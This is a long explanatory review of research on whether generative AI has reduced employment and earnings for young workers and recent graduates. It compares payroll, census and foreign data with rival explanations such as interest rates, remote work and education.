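The sceptics worried about a shortage of work would therefore fund ways to share income, those worried about a shortage of first jobs would fund paid placements, and those worried about a loss of trust in grades would fund exams that students cannot hand to AI.

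### Where the four views disagree about the facts

Some of the disagreement concerns what universities are for, which no data can settle. Much of the rest comes down to questions of fact:

- Are new graduates struggling because they lack skills that employers want, or because employers are offering fewer first jobs? The more it is the latter, the less any curriculum can do.
- How much of that difficulty has AI caused? If most of it comes from an ordinary hiring slump, rebuilding degrees around AI could be a costly mistake.
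- Will employers go on paying people to direct and check AI? Teaching its use in every discipline makes little sense as job preparation if they won't.
- Can anyone predict which skills will keep their value for the length of a degree and the first years of a career? Moving teaching towards what AI does badly requires such predictions, and the economic case for general education relies on a broader one about reasoning.
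- Does using AI in coursework build students' ability to judge its output or weaken it, and does the answer differ for beginners?
- Can students gain through a university the experience that they used to gain in junior jobs?
- Can universities change their courses before the skills they have chosen go out of date?
- Do graduates of changed programmes find better work than similar graduates of unchanged ones, and do they do so without simply taking jobs from them?

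## What employment records show about young workers and new graduates

Since late 2022, American employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties into the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in those occupations has kept growing. Graduates of the most exposed majors have also found it harder to get a first job and have earned less in it. Evidence from other countries is more mixed. These findings alone do not show that AI is the cause.

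### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known figures come from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The Stanford economists first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

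The study matches employees' job titles to occupations, ranks the occupations by their GPT-4-rated beta scores and divides them into five groups. The most exposed group includes software developers, and the least exposed includes cleaners and manual workers. Because beta scores mainly separate desk work from manual work, the study mostly compares young people in offices with young people elsewhere. It sorts people by age and occupation, not by degree, and many of its young workers never went to university.

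The study shows no sign of mass job loss among workers overall. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, since employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10% among those aged 35 to 49.

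### What "19% below pace" means

Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise these figures by saying that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed ones. In November 2022, about 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The table starts from 100 young workers.

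| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if both groups had grown by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 57 | 50.7 | 62.7 |
| Less exposed | 43 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| All | 100 | 98.0 | 110.0 |

The actual 50.7 is 19% less than 62.7.

The shortfall can grow even if no jobs are lost, because a young person who takes a less exposed job instead of a more exposed one lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. If employers had moved 6 of the 100 jobs from the first row to the second, the shortfall would be about 21%, although just as many young people would be working. In the data, young people's total employment fell by 1.9% while overall employment at these firms grew, so moves into less exposed occupations did not make up for the whole decline.

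Earlier versions of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave smaller figures that are not directly comparable with the 19%. The first reported a 13% relative decline using data to July 2025, and the November version reported 16% using data to September. Both figures came from a statistical model that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so a firm that cut hiring equally across all jobs did not add to the gap. The 19% comes from comparing simple totals. By that method, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the next eleven months. The within-firm estimates still show a relative decline, but they now depend more on how the researchers process the data.

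The decline also varies by region and sex. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, young people's employment fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. Employment fell more steeply among young women than young men because more of the women work in the exposed occupations that are shrinking.

### Fewer hires and steady pay

A narrow age group shrinks quickly when firms hire less. Workers leave the 22–25 group when they turn 26, so even if nobody quit or was laid off, firms would have to replace the whole group every four years to keep it the same size.

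The payroll records suggest that this is what happened. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed for workers of every age and level of exposure to AI. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If firms had been pushing young staff out of exposed jobs, departures there should have risen. Hiring rates, however, diverged between the two groups of young workers.

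Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to compare occupations in which people mainly use Claude to automate tasks with those in which they mainly use it to complement their work. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations whose automation share was one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30, and not statistically distinguishable from zero for those over 40. Complementary use was not associated with falling employment, and workers over 40 did slightly better where it was common. This evidence is suggestive, but the automation and complement labels are based on only one company's customers.

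Pay has changed little by comparison. Base salaries changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and starting salaries for young recruits had no obvious relationship with exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true of older workers too. The records leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. They also cover only pay in the jobs people got, so a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a waiter does not lower programmers' recorded pay.

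### How well the payroll sample represents the country

ADP's clients in the study are larger than typical American firms, and few have under ten employees. Compared with the US economy, the sample has more manufacturing and wholesale trade, less retail and hospitality, and more people in occupations exposed to AI. If small firms have taken on the young workers that large ones no longer hire, the data would not show it.

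Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. In the payroll data, employment of young workers grew by 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the difference was only 2.2 points and could have been zero. In professional, information and financial services, the differences in the two sources were similar, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. Most of the discrepancy came from education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in the survey grew much faster in exposed occupations than in others.

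The Census Bureau changed its population estimates for 2024, which explains part of the disagreement. The payroll study seems to describe young office workers in business services fairly well, but it probably exaggerates the gap for the country as a whole, at least up to 2024.

### Hiring by industry and state

Lee Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, avoided the problem of ADP's client list by using government records that link employees to employers. Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* (2026) covers workers aged 22 to 24 and compares combinations of industry and state, such as software publishing in Texas. After statistical adjustment, their employment fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of these combinations over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. In less exposed industries it was stable.

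Tucker attributes most of the fall to a drop in hiring immediately after the release. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but a recovered rate can still mean fewer hires, because the rate is the number of hires divided by the number of people already employed. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 young people and hires 200 a quarter, a rate of 20%. If its young workforce shrinks to 880, hiring 176 a quarter brings the rate back to 20%, even though there are 12% fewer openings for graduates.

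These records cover far more employers than the ADP sample, but they group people by industry, not occupation, so a receptionist at a software company counts as exposed, while a programmer at a builder's merchant probably does not. The same association between exposure and weaker youth hiring appears in most sectors, not just technology. Young people's earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries.

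*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) extends this comparison to the end of 2025 for 21 states. Compared with the year before ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds was about 13% lower in the most exposed fifth of industries and about 9% higher in the rest. By the Stanford method, that is a shortfall of about 20%, which is close to the Stanford result. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two studies use different ages, dates and groupings, but it makes the Stanford result less likely to be peculiar to ADP's clients. Employment of 35- to 44-year-olds in the exposed industries showed no clear change.

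Meng and Chen got less certain results from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. Using national totals up to September 2026, they found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen by about 12% relative to other workers, although the number of young people in those occupations had hardly changed. When they gave equal weight to each combination of occupation and state, the relative decline shrank to 2%, which could easily be due to chance.

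They also warn against measuring the role of hiring too precisely. Someone who starts a job and leaves it within the same quarter counts as one hire and one departure in some statistics and as neither in others. The counting method changes how much of the decline researchers attribute to hires and how much to departures, but not the decline itself.

### Where graduates of exposed majors ended up

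Studies of particular occupations or industries cannot follow people who never enter them. In *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper published in September, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) instead follow graduates, linking records of their bachelor's degrees, including their majors, to records of their employment and earnings in any industry.

Orr and colleagues score each major by the exposure to AI of the occupations its graduates entered before ChatGPT. If half of a major's graduates became programmers, an occupation scored 0.8, and half became sales managers, scored 0.4, the major would score 0.6. They divide majors into ten groups by score and ask whether later graduating classes did worse, compared with both earlier classes and graduates of less exposed majors.

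For the most exposed tenth of majors, which includes computer science, the share of graduates with any recorded job in the quarter after graduation fell by 5 percentage points, and initial earnings among those with jobs fell by 13%. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors are working retail*, notes that economists would expect a loss of about this size from graduating into a severe recession, but there was no recession. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, reports that other exposed majors had smaller declines in employment and that earnings in the most exposed group had started to weaken before ChatGPT's release.

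About half of the earnings loss came from graduates going into different industries, with fewer in information and professional services and more in shops, restaurants and hotels. The other half came from lower earnings within industries, perhaps partly because graduates took more junior jobs.

The move between industries helps explain how graduates can lose so much even though the Stanford study finds steady pay. For example, nine graduates might earn $60,000 each at software firms while a tenth, who would have earned the same there, works in a shop for $24,000. Their average pay is then 6% lower than if all ten worked in software, although no software firm has cut salaries.

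The gaps narrow as graduates gain experience. Those who entered the labour market after ChatGPT's release changed jobs more often than earlier classes, which suggests that some took a poor first job and then found a better one. But employment and earnings in the most exposed majors had not fully recovered by the end of Orr and colleagues' data. The classes they studied chose their majors before most students had reason to worry about AI. Gioino reports that computer science enrolment has since fallen, and was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier. Fewer new computer science graduates will therefore compete for jobs around the end of the decade.

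Many graduates worked in jobs that did not require a degree long before ChatGPT, so changes in the employment figures matter more than their levels. Gioino cites an analysis in which 52% of graduates were in such jobs within a year of graduating, and 45% still were a decade later. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put this underemployment rate at 42% for recent graduates in the second quarter of 2026. Their unemployment rate was 5.6%, higher than the national rate.

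Unemployment figures alone show no sudden worsening for recent graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

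This is compatible with the Census results. A computer science graduate who works in a restaurant counts as employed. If the most exposed majors produce a tenth of all graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment lowers the rate for all graduates by only half a point, which could easily go undetected in a household survey. The damage so far seems concentrated in a few majors, whose graduates seem to be getting worse first jobs more than going long periods without work.

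### Young workers in other countries

Sweden has had a similar but smaller decline. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) used records of the whole Swedish workforce to compare occupations within the same employers. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of workers over 50 had risen by 1.3%. The decline for young Swedes is about a third of the Stanford study's older figure of 16%, the closest American equivalent, which also compares jobs within firms.

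Norway has had no clear decline in employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, although Norwegians are among the world's heaviest users of it. In *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, Hernæs and Kostøl (2026) counted every private-sector employee up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.3% in the least exposed fifth. They found some signs of a decline for young people in a few occupations, such as software development, but none across the most exposed fifth.

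The Norwegian estimate for young workers is imprecise, so it does not rule out a modest decline. The youngest group in the main comparison also covers ages 21 to 30, which could hide a decline among the very youngest, since the gap in the American data is much smaller after age 25. Norway's strong job protection is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the two countries' results. Employers who cannot easily dismiss staff have more reason to save money by not hiring, and Hernæs and Kostøl cite a study of 39 countries in which AI exposure reduced job postings more where protection was stricter.

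Results from other countries are just as varied. Hernæs and Kostøl report that Finnish researchers who copied the Stanford design found no effect. In British data, employment was only 0.3% lower in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, and the losses were concentrated in junior and highly paid positions. Meng and Chen describe French data in which employers hired fewer young people into highly exposed jobs but also ended fewer young people's contracts, which could offset some of the fall in hiring.

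Denmark has the most informative records, because researchers there know which workers and firms use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys of chatbot use to official employment records. They ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or working hours two years after ChatGPT's release, both for workers who used chatbots and for workplaces that adopted them. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of their study, reports the same for early-career jobs.

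Yet early-career employment in Denmark as a whole has declined in a pattern similar to the American one, according to Hernæs and Kostøl's account of Humlum and Vestergaard's study. The study found that AI adoption at workers' own workplaces did not drive this decline. A fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI therefore does not by itself show that the employers using AI are the ones cutting back.

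## How much of the decline AI has caused

AI has probably caused some of the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, and a larger share of the fall since 2024 than of the earlier fall. Nobody has isolated AI's contribution. Exposed occupations also differ from others in how fast they grew during the pandemic, how easily people can do them from home and how many graduates they employ. Several of these differences started to affect employment shortly before ChatGPT's release.

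### The weakening before ChatGPT

If AI caused the whole decline, exposed occupations should not have weakened before firms had useful AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* tests this with monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. For each of 22 broad occupational groups, it divides the number of people claiming by the number employed, which approximates the chance that a worker is unemployed and claiming. The least exposed group is construction, and the most exposed is computing and mathematics.

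People in occupations exposed to AI are usually less likely than others to claim unemployment benefits. This gap widened in 2020 and 2021, when they could work from home, then narrowed sharply from early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November. In some quarters of 2023–25 it disappeared. Yet the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release, when AI was spreading fastest. An earlier AI tool is unlikely to have caused the rise in risk. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot came out in June 2022, but it cannot explain why the risk also rose for office administrators.

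The researchers then tested whether interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022, could explain the decline. When they only compared exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, they estimated that the release had a large effect. When they also let exposed occupations respond more strongly to interest rates, that effect became statistically insignificant, and including it added almost nothing to the model's ability to explain the data.

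This is good evidence against attributing every change after November 2022 to AI, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect. Interest rates stayed high for much of the period after the release, so the model can't easily separate their effect from AI's. Unemployment insurance claims also miss most new graduates, who usually haven't worked long enough to qualify. If firms kept their staff but stopped recruiting beginners, as payroll records suggest, claims would barely change.

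The same researchers therefore looked at 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT came out, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already taking a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had. They were also falling behind in well-paid jobs generally, which points to a broader problem for new graduates.

When the researchers counted only first jobs that began within 12 months of May of the graduation year, 2023 graduates who entered exposed jobs still found work faster than their classmates, by about the same margin as before the pandemic. Without that limit, graduates entering exposed jobs appear to have begun taking longer than their classmates to find work after 2022. This is because the job records end in December 2024, so they capture up to three years of job hunting for older classes and only a few months for the class of 2024.

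### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, make the fullest case that rising interest rates caused the decline. Both are economists at Google, which benefits if AI isn't blamed for unemployment. Using 238 million American job postings, they found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as rates began to rise, and fell for the rest of the year.

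They also argue that firms could not have automated so quickly. In the Stanford payroll study, almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let firms build ChatGPT's model into their own software in March of that year, and it didn't launch a version of ChatGPT with business-grade privacy protections until August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

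The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early‑Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) found a similar result with a different exposure score, based on how people actually use Claude. Postings for exposed occupations began to fall behind before 2022, and the trend did not clearly change after ChatGPT's release. The gap stopped growing after 2023, although AI kept improving.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, mostly have little exposure to AI. But they conceded part of the argument about timing. In their within-firm estimates, young people's relative decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they attributed at least part of the earlier fall to other causes. This makes the rest of the decline easier to attribute to AI, because firms had had time to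 adopt it by 2024. However, the 2024 date is uncertain because these estimates depend heavily on how the data are processed.

In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how far, in percentage points, young people's employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026.

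| What the comparison allows for | Firms in the records since 2018 | Firms in the records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in the first column and little in the second. But the test's measure of sensitivity is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects their effect on industries that produce goods. It could miss a software company that stopped hiring because higher rates reduced its funding from investors. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, about 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% of those in the least exposed.

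A related explanation is that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. In the payroll records, which go back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020. It had fallen back to that level by the time ChatGPT came out, and it is now about 17 points below it. Overhiring alone does not explain this further decline.

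A tax change could also have discouraged hiring. From 2022, American firms had to spread the deduction for research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years. A start-up that spent its entire revenue on developers previously had no taxable profit, but did under the new rule. This may have affected hiring at some software companies, but it explains little of the wider pattern, because excluding computer occupations hardly changes the payroll gap and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

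### How one cut in hiring can look like a growing problem

Iscenko and Curto Millet offer an explanation for why the decline is concentrated among young workers. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 stops hiring for a year but dismisses nobody, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. A hiring freeze that treats every applicant equally can therefore appear to target young workers.

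The same arithmetic weakens an argument on the other side. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept growing long after interest rates had stopped rising, and even as they fell. But a single cut in recruitment can reduce the number of young workers for four years. Suppose employers in an occupation recruit 100 people a year at age 22, all of whom stay, so that the occupation has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If employers cut recruitment to 80 a year and keep it there, the occupation has 380 such workers after one year, 360 after two and 320 after four.

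The continuing decline is evidence against a temporary shock, because hiring would have recovered when the shock passed. It is much weaker evidence against any cause that lowered hiring in 2022 and kept it low. Real employers also recruit people aged 23 to 25, so after such a cut the young workforce would stop shrinking in less than four years. If the gap is still growing in 2027, a single cut in 2022 will no longer explain it well.

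Ageing alone does not explain why exposed occupations did worse than others, because workers in all occupations get older. The exposed occupations may recruit more people straight from university, at 22 or later, while others take many of their young workers at 18. If so, a general hiring slowdown would hurt the exposed occupations more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations where few people have degrees.

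Job postings are harder to reconcile with the claim that AI is replacing beginners in particular. If it were, postings for junior jobs should have fallen further than those for senior jobs in the same exposed occupations, but the Google economists and the New York Fed both found that the two fell roughly in parallel. The New York Fed's economists concluded that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not its main cause. Postings are an imperfect guide to hiring, partly because AI makes it easy for firms to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling. But it is not obvious why this would affect junior postings more than senior ones, so it doesn't readily explain the parallel decline.

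### Remote work

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel et al., 2026), a New York Fed article, attributes 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. Beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so firms whose teams work from home may prefer to hire people who already have experience.

The three economists compared occupations that people can easily do from home, such as software engineering, with those they cannot, such as mechanical engineering. Between 2017–19 and 2022–24, unemployment in the remote occupations rose by almost a percentage point among young graduates and fell slightly among older ones. In the other occupations, young graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates rose in 2020 but soon returned to normal. Because a large share of young graduates are in remote occupations, the extra unemployment there accounts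 for 64% of the rise among all young graduates.

Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose only from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, so remote work's 64% share would be about 0.4 percentage points. The labour market has since weakened. The New York Fed (2026) reports that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026. The age ranges and periods differ, but if remote work still adds only 0.4 points, it accounts for about a fifth of this larger rise.

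Emanuel and co-authors also have evidence of how this might work, from software engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer. The engineers received more feedback when they sat beside their colleagues, and the youngest benefited most. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After the offices reopened, it went back to hiring beginners, except on teams spread across several places. This makes the explanation credible, though the evidence covers only one occupation at one company.

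The effect of AI is harder to separate from that of remote work, because people can do most AI-exposed work remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only two occupations suited to remote work among the fifth least exposed to AI. As the table above shows, the pattern in Emanuel's study persists among occupations with similar AI exposure, and the payroll gap persists among occupations with similar amounts of remote work. Lambert and Schindler, in an earlier study of online profiles, found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that study's method as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires going to young people.

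Jobs that people must do on site help separate the effect of AI from that of remote work, because some of them, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, are exposed to AI. Within on-site occupations, young people's employment has still grown more slowly where exposure is higher, so remote work can't explain the whole decline. It may still explain an important part. In their study of summer 2026, Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that offer more remote work. The two causes may also reinforce each other, since firms that moved to remote work seem to have been quicker to adopt generative AI.

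### Education as a rival cause or as the way AI acts

The share of workers with degrees is the only characteristic in the table that removes much of the gap. Controlling for it reduces the gap from 17.9 points to 9.1 among firms with records since 2018, and from 19.3 to 5.9 among those with records since 2021. In both columns, the estimates in the last two rows are too imprecise to rule out zero at the 5% level.

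One interpretation is that something other than AI has hurt educated young people's job prospects. The pandemic disrupted their schooling, for example, so employers may find recent graduates less prepared. Occupations that employ many graduates would then shrink whether or not AI could do the work, and the smaller estimates of AI's effect would be more accurate.

The other interpretation is that education is the channel through which AI acts. Formal education mostly teaches codified knowledge, which is written down, and language models learn from written text. An occupation that relies on this knowledge may therefore need many graduates and also involve much work that AI can do. If so, controlling for education removes part of the effect that researchers are trying to measure.

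Suppose AI cut young people's employment by 20% in every graduate occupation and left all other occupations alone. A comparison of graduate occupations with each other would find no link between exposure to AI and job losses, even though AI had caused all of them. But the data would look the same if employers had cut graduate hiring by 20% because of poor schooling. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the statistics because there are no highly educated occupations that AI barely affects to use as a comparison. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35% of workers have degrees.

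Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without education as the two ends of a range for the link between AI exposure and employment. Other causes could still account for some of that link at either end.

Occupations that employ few graduates are more informative. Where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations and rose in the least exposed. A decline in the quality of graduates would not explain that difference. Where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and differed much less by exposure. This pattern is consistent with both a wider problem for graduates and a separate effect linked to AI.

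### Unemployment among new graduates in 2026

In September 2026, several news outlets covered Fairlie and Wu's study of that summer's unemployment, reporting that AI had not hit recent graduates. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports that summer unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying was 6.3% in 2022, 7.8% in 2024 and 7.3% in 2026.

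Graduates' unemployment was lower than two years earlier, even though firms were using far more AI. This is evidence against a rapid, general collapse in demand for graduates. It is weaker evidence about occupations exposed to AI, since graduates who settle for work in other fields count as employed.

*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, compares young graduates with people of the same age who have no degree. The graduates' jobs are more exposed to AI. They average 1.00 on a scale where the average occupation scores 0, while the other group's jobs average −0.61. Yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the past two to three years. If AI were the main problem, graduates should have fared worse.

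This comparison also counts against explanations that apply only to graduates, such as the pandemic's effect on their education. It suggests that much of young people's difficulty comes from weak hiring across the economy. But payroll records show that the jobs they do find have shifted away from occupations exposed to AI, which weak hiring in general does not explain. AI can have a substantial effect on which jobs young people get while accounting for only a small part of their unemployment. The unemployment figures don't support a conclusion much stronger than SIEPR's, that the tough market "may be partly due to AI."

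### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

The studies above cannot show whether the employers cutting back are the ones using AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses online career profiles to track junior and senior employees at about 281,000 American firms. It separates the 10,433 firms that had advertised by March 2025 for someone to build generative AI into their operations from the rest.

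From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed parallel trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It then fell at the adopters from the start of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment showed no similar break from its trend. Junior employment fell mainly because the adopters hired less, and it fell more in occupations exposed to AI. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in the adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not in those for senior jobs.

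Firms that adopt AI differ from others in many ways, most obviously in size, so Hosseini and Lichtinger tested several other explanations. The result holds when they compare juniors with seniors at the same firm, which rules out anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as a shortage of money. They also found no sign that juniors' jobs at adopting firms had been unusually sensitive to past interest-rate surprises. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before a firm's first advertisement, began falling about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

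This is the best evidence that AI has reduced junior hiring, but the decline began surprisingly early. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that some firms stopped recruiting for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, though they cannot test this with their data. If they are right, the objection that firms could not have automated so fast is much weaker, and some of the lost jobs could return if AI does less than those firms expected. A firm might also advertise for an AI specialist as part of a wider reorganisation that would have cut junior jobs anyway.

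The effect also covers a limited part of the economy, since adopting firms account for about 16% of jobs in the data. If they also employ about 16% of juniors, a 9% fall in their junior jobs removes about 1.4% of all junior jobs. For AI to explain most of the payroll gap, it would have to reduce hiring at many firms that never advertised for such a specialist. That is possible, since employees often use chatbots without any formal project.

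Danish evidence, however, suggests that AI has not caused the decline. The latest survey in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountancy, journalism and software development. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use neither hired fewer young people nor lost more of them than other workplaces, even where employers also provided their own chatbots and training.

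AI was changing people's work. About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Among users at workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% had taken on entirely new tasks as a result, twice the share at workplaces that did not. Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, so strict employment law probably does not explain the lack of job losses.

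The two studies define adoption differently, which may explain much of their disagreement. The Danish study counts firms that encourage employees to use chatbots, while the American study counts firms that hire people to redesign their processes around AI. Hiring for this is a bigger step, so the American study may have picked out the firms most intent on automating junior work. The Danish survey covers adoption more fully, and its "non-adopters" are less likely to have been using AI all along. But it ends in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, so it cannot show whether employers have cut back since.

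Comparisons between employers can also miss jobs lost to AI. If a firm that uses AI wins customers from one that does not, the second firm may stop hiring. Both may also cut back on hiring because they expect AI to improve. In either case, AI reduces employment, but no more at adopters than at their rivals, so the Danish result does not rule out AI as a cause of some of the decline.

Comparing whole regions can capture some of these wider effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped American states by how much their workforces use Claude. In the states that used it most, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states that used it least. The heaviest-using states probably also have more technology companies and more remote work, so this comparison is only modest evidence that AI caused the decline.

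### Data that could separate the explanations

The rival explanations make different predictions about the next few years.

| If the main cause is | The gap for young workers in exposed occupations should |
|---|---|
| AI | Keep growing as AI improves, especially where firms automate junior tasks |
| High interest rates | Narrow some time after rates fall |
| Remote work | Narrow at firms that bring their teams back together |
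| Worse-prepared graduates | Shrink as students whose schooling the pandemic did not disrupt start work |

These predictions are useful but not conclusive, because several causes can operate at once. A better test needs monthly records of every worker's age, occupation and employer, linked to records of what each employer uses AI for and when that use began. No American source has all of this. ADP removes the names of its client firms, so researchers cannot match them to records of AI use, and the monthly household survey includes too few young people in each occupation.

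Even with complete records, researchers would struggle to isolate AI's effect, because firms choose when to adopt it and often change other things at the same time. The best evidence would come from large employers that introduce the same system to different offices in random order and report how many beginners each office hires. Researchers would still have to compare local labour markets to find out how adoption affects competitors.

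A new round of the Danish survey would be a quicker improvement, because Denmark already has the employment records. Linking them to AI use in 2025 and 2026 would show whether employers that now use agents have started hiring fewer beginners.

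## Which skills lose value and which gain it

Since 2022, in American occupations exposed to AI, the pay gain from an extra year of schooling has fallen and the gain from early work experience has risen. Both changes are small, and researchers disagree about the one for schooling. The changes are consistent with AI replacing knowledge people learn from books, but pay also depends on which tasks AI leaves for people and how quickly their skills go out of date.

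### Codified and tacit knowledge

Language models learn from text, so they should first replace codified knowledge, such as a tax adviser's knowledge of the tax code. Her sense of which clients leave things out is tacit knowledge, which she gained by practice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that language models could also make tacit knowledge more valuable, because people usually need it to interpret written instructions and adapt them to real situations.

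Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this pattern in their payroll records. They had an LLM score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for reliance on codified knowledge and, separately, on tacit knowledge. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Employment of mid-career and older workers has grown faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

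The result for young workers is weaker because it stops being statistically significant once the economists account for the share of workers with degrees. The study defines codified knowledge largely as what formal education teaches, so it cannot easily separate AI's effect from anything else that has hurt graduates. The result for experienced workers remains significant after the same adjustment, but it concerns people who already have tacit knowledge. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) finds that higher-paid workers have more tacit knowledge and suggests that new graduates have too little to protect them.

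### What schooling and experience now pay

If AI makes codified knowledge plentiful, pay should change too. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) presents a model that adds a worker's codified knowledge to the AI's. Suppose one accountant has 12 units of codified knowledge and her less educated colleague has 10. If pay is proportional to the total, she earns 20% more. If AI gives each of them another 10 units, the totals are 22 and 20, and her advantage halves to 10%, although both now produce more. Tacit knowledge enters the model separately, so its value can rise when codified knowledge becomes plentiful.

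They tested this on American household survey data from 2018 to June 2026, comparing the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed. Before ChatGPT's release, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% higher pay in the most exposed occupations. After the release, this return fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. With a fall of that size, four extra years of schooling would be associated with about 32% higher pay instead of 35%.

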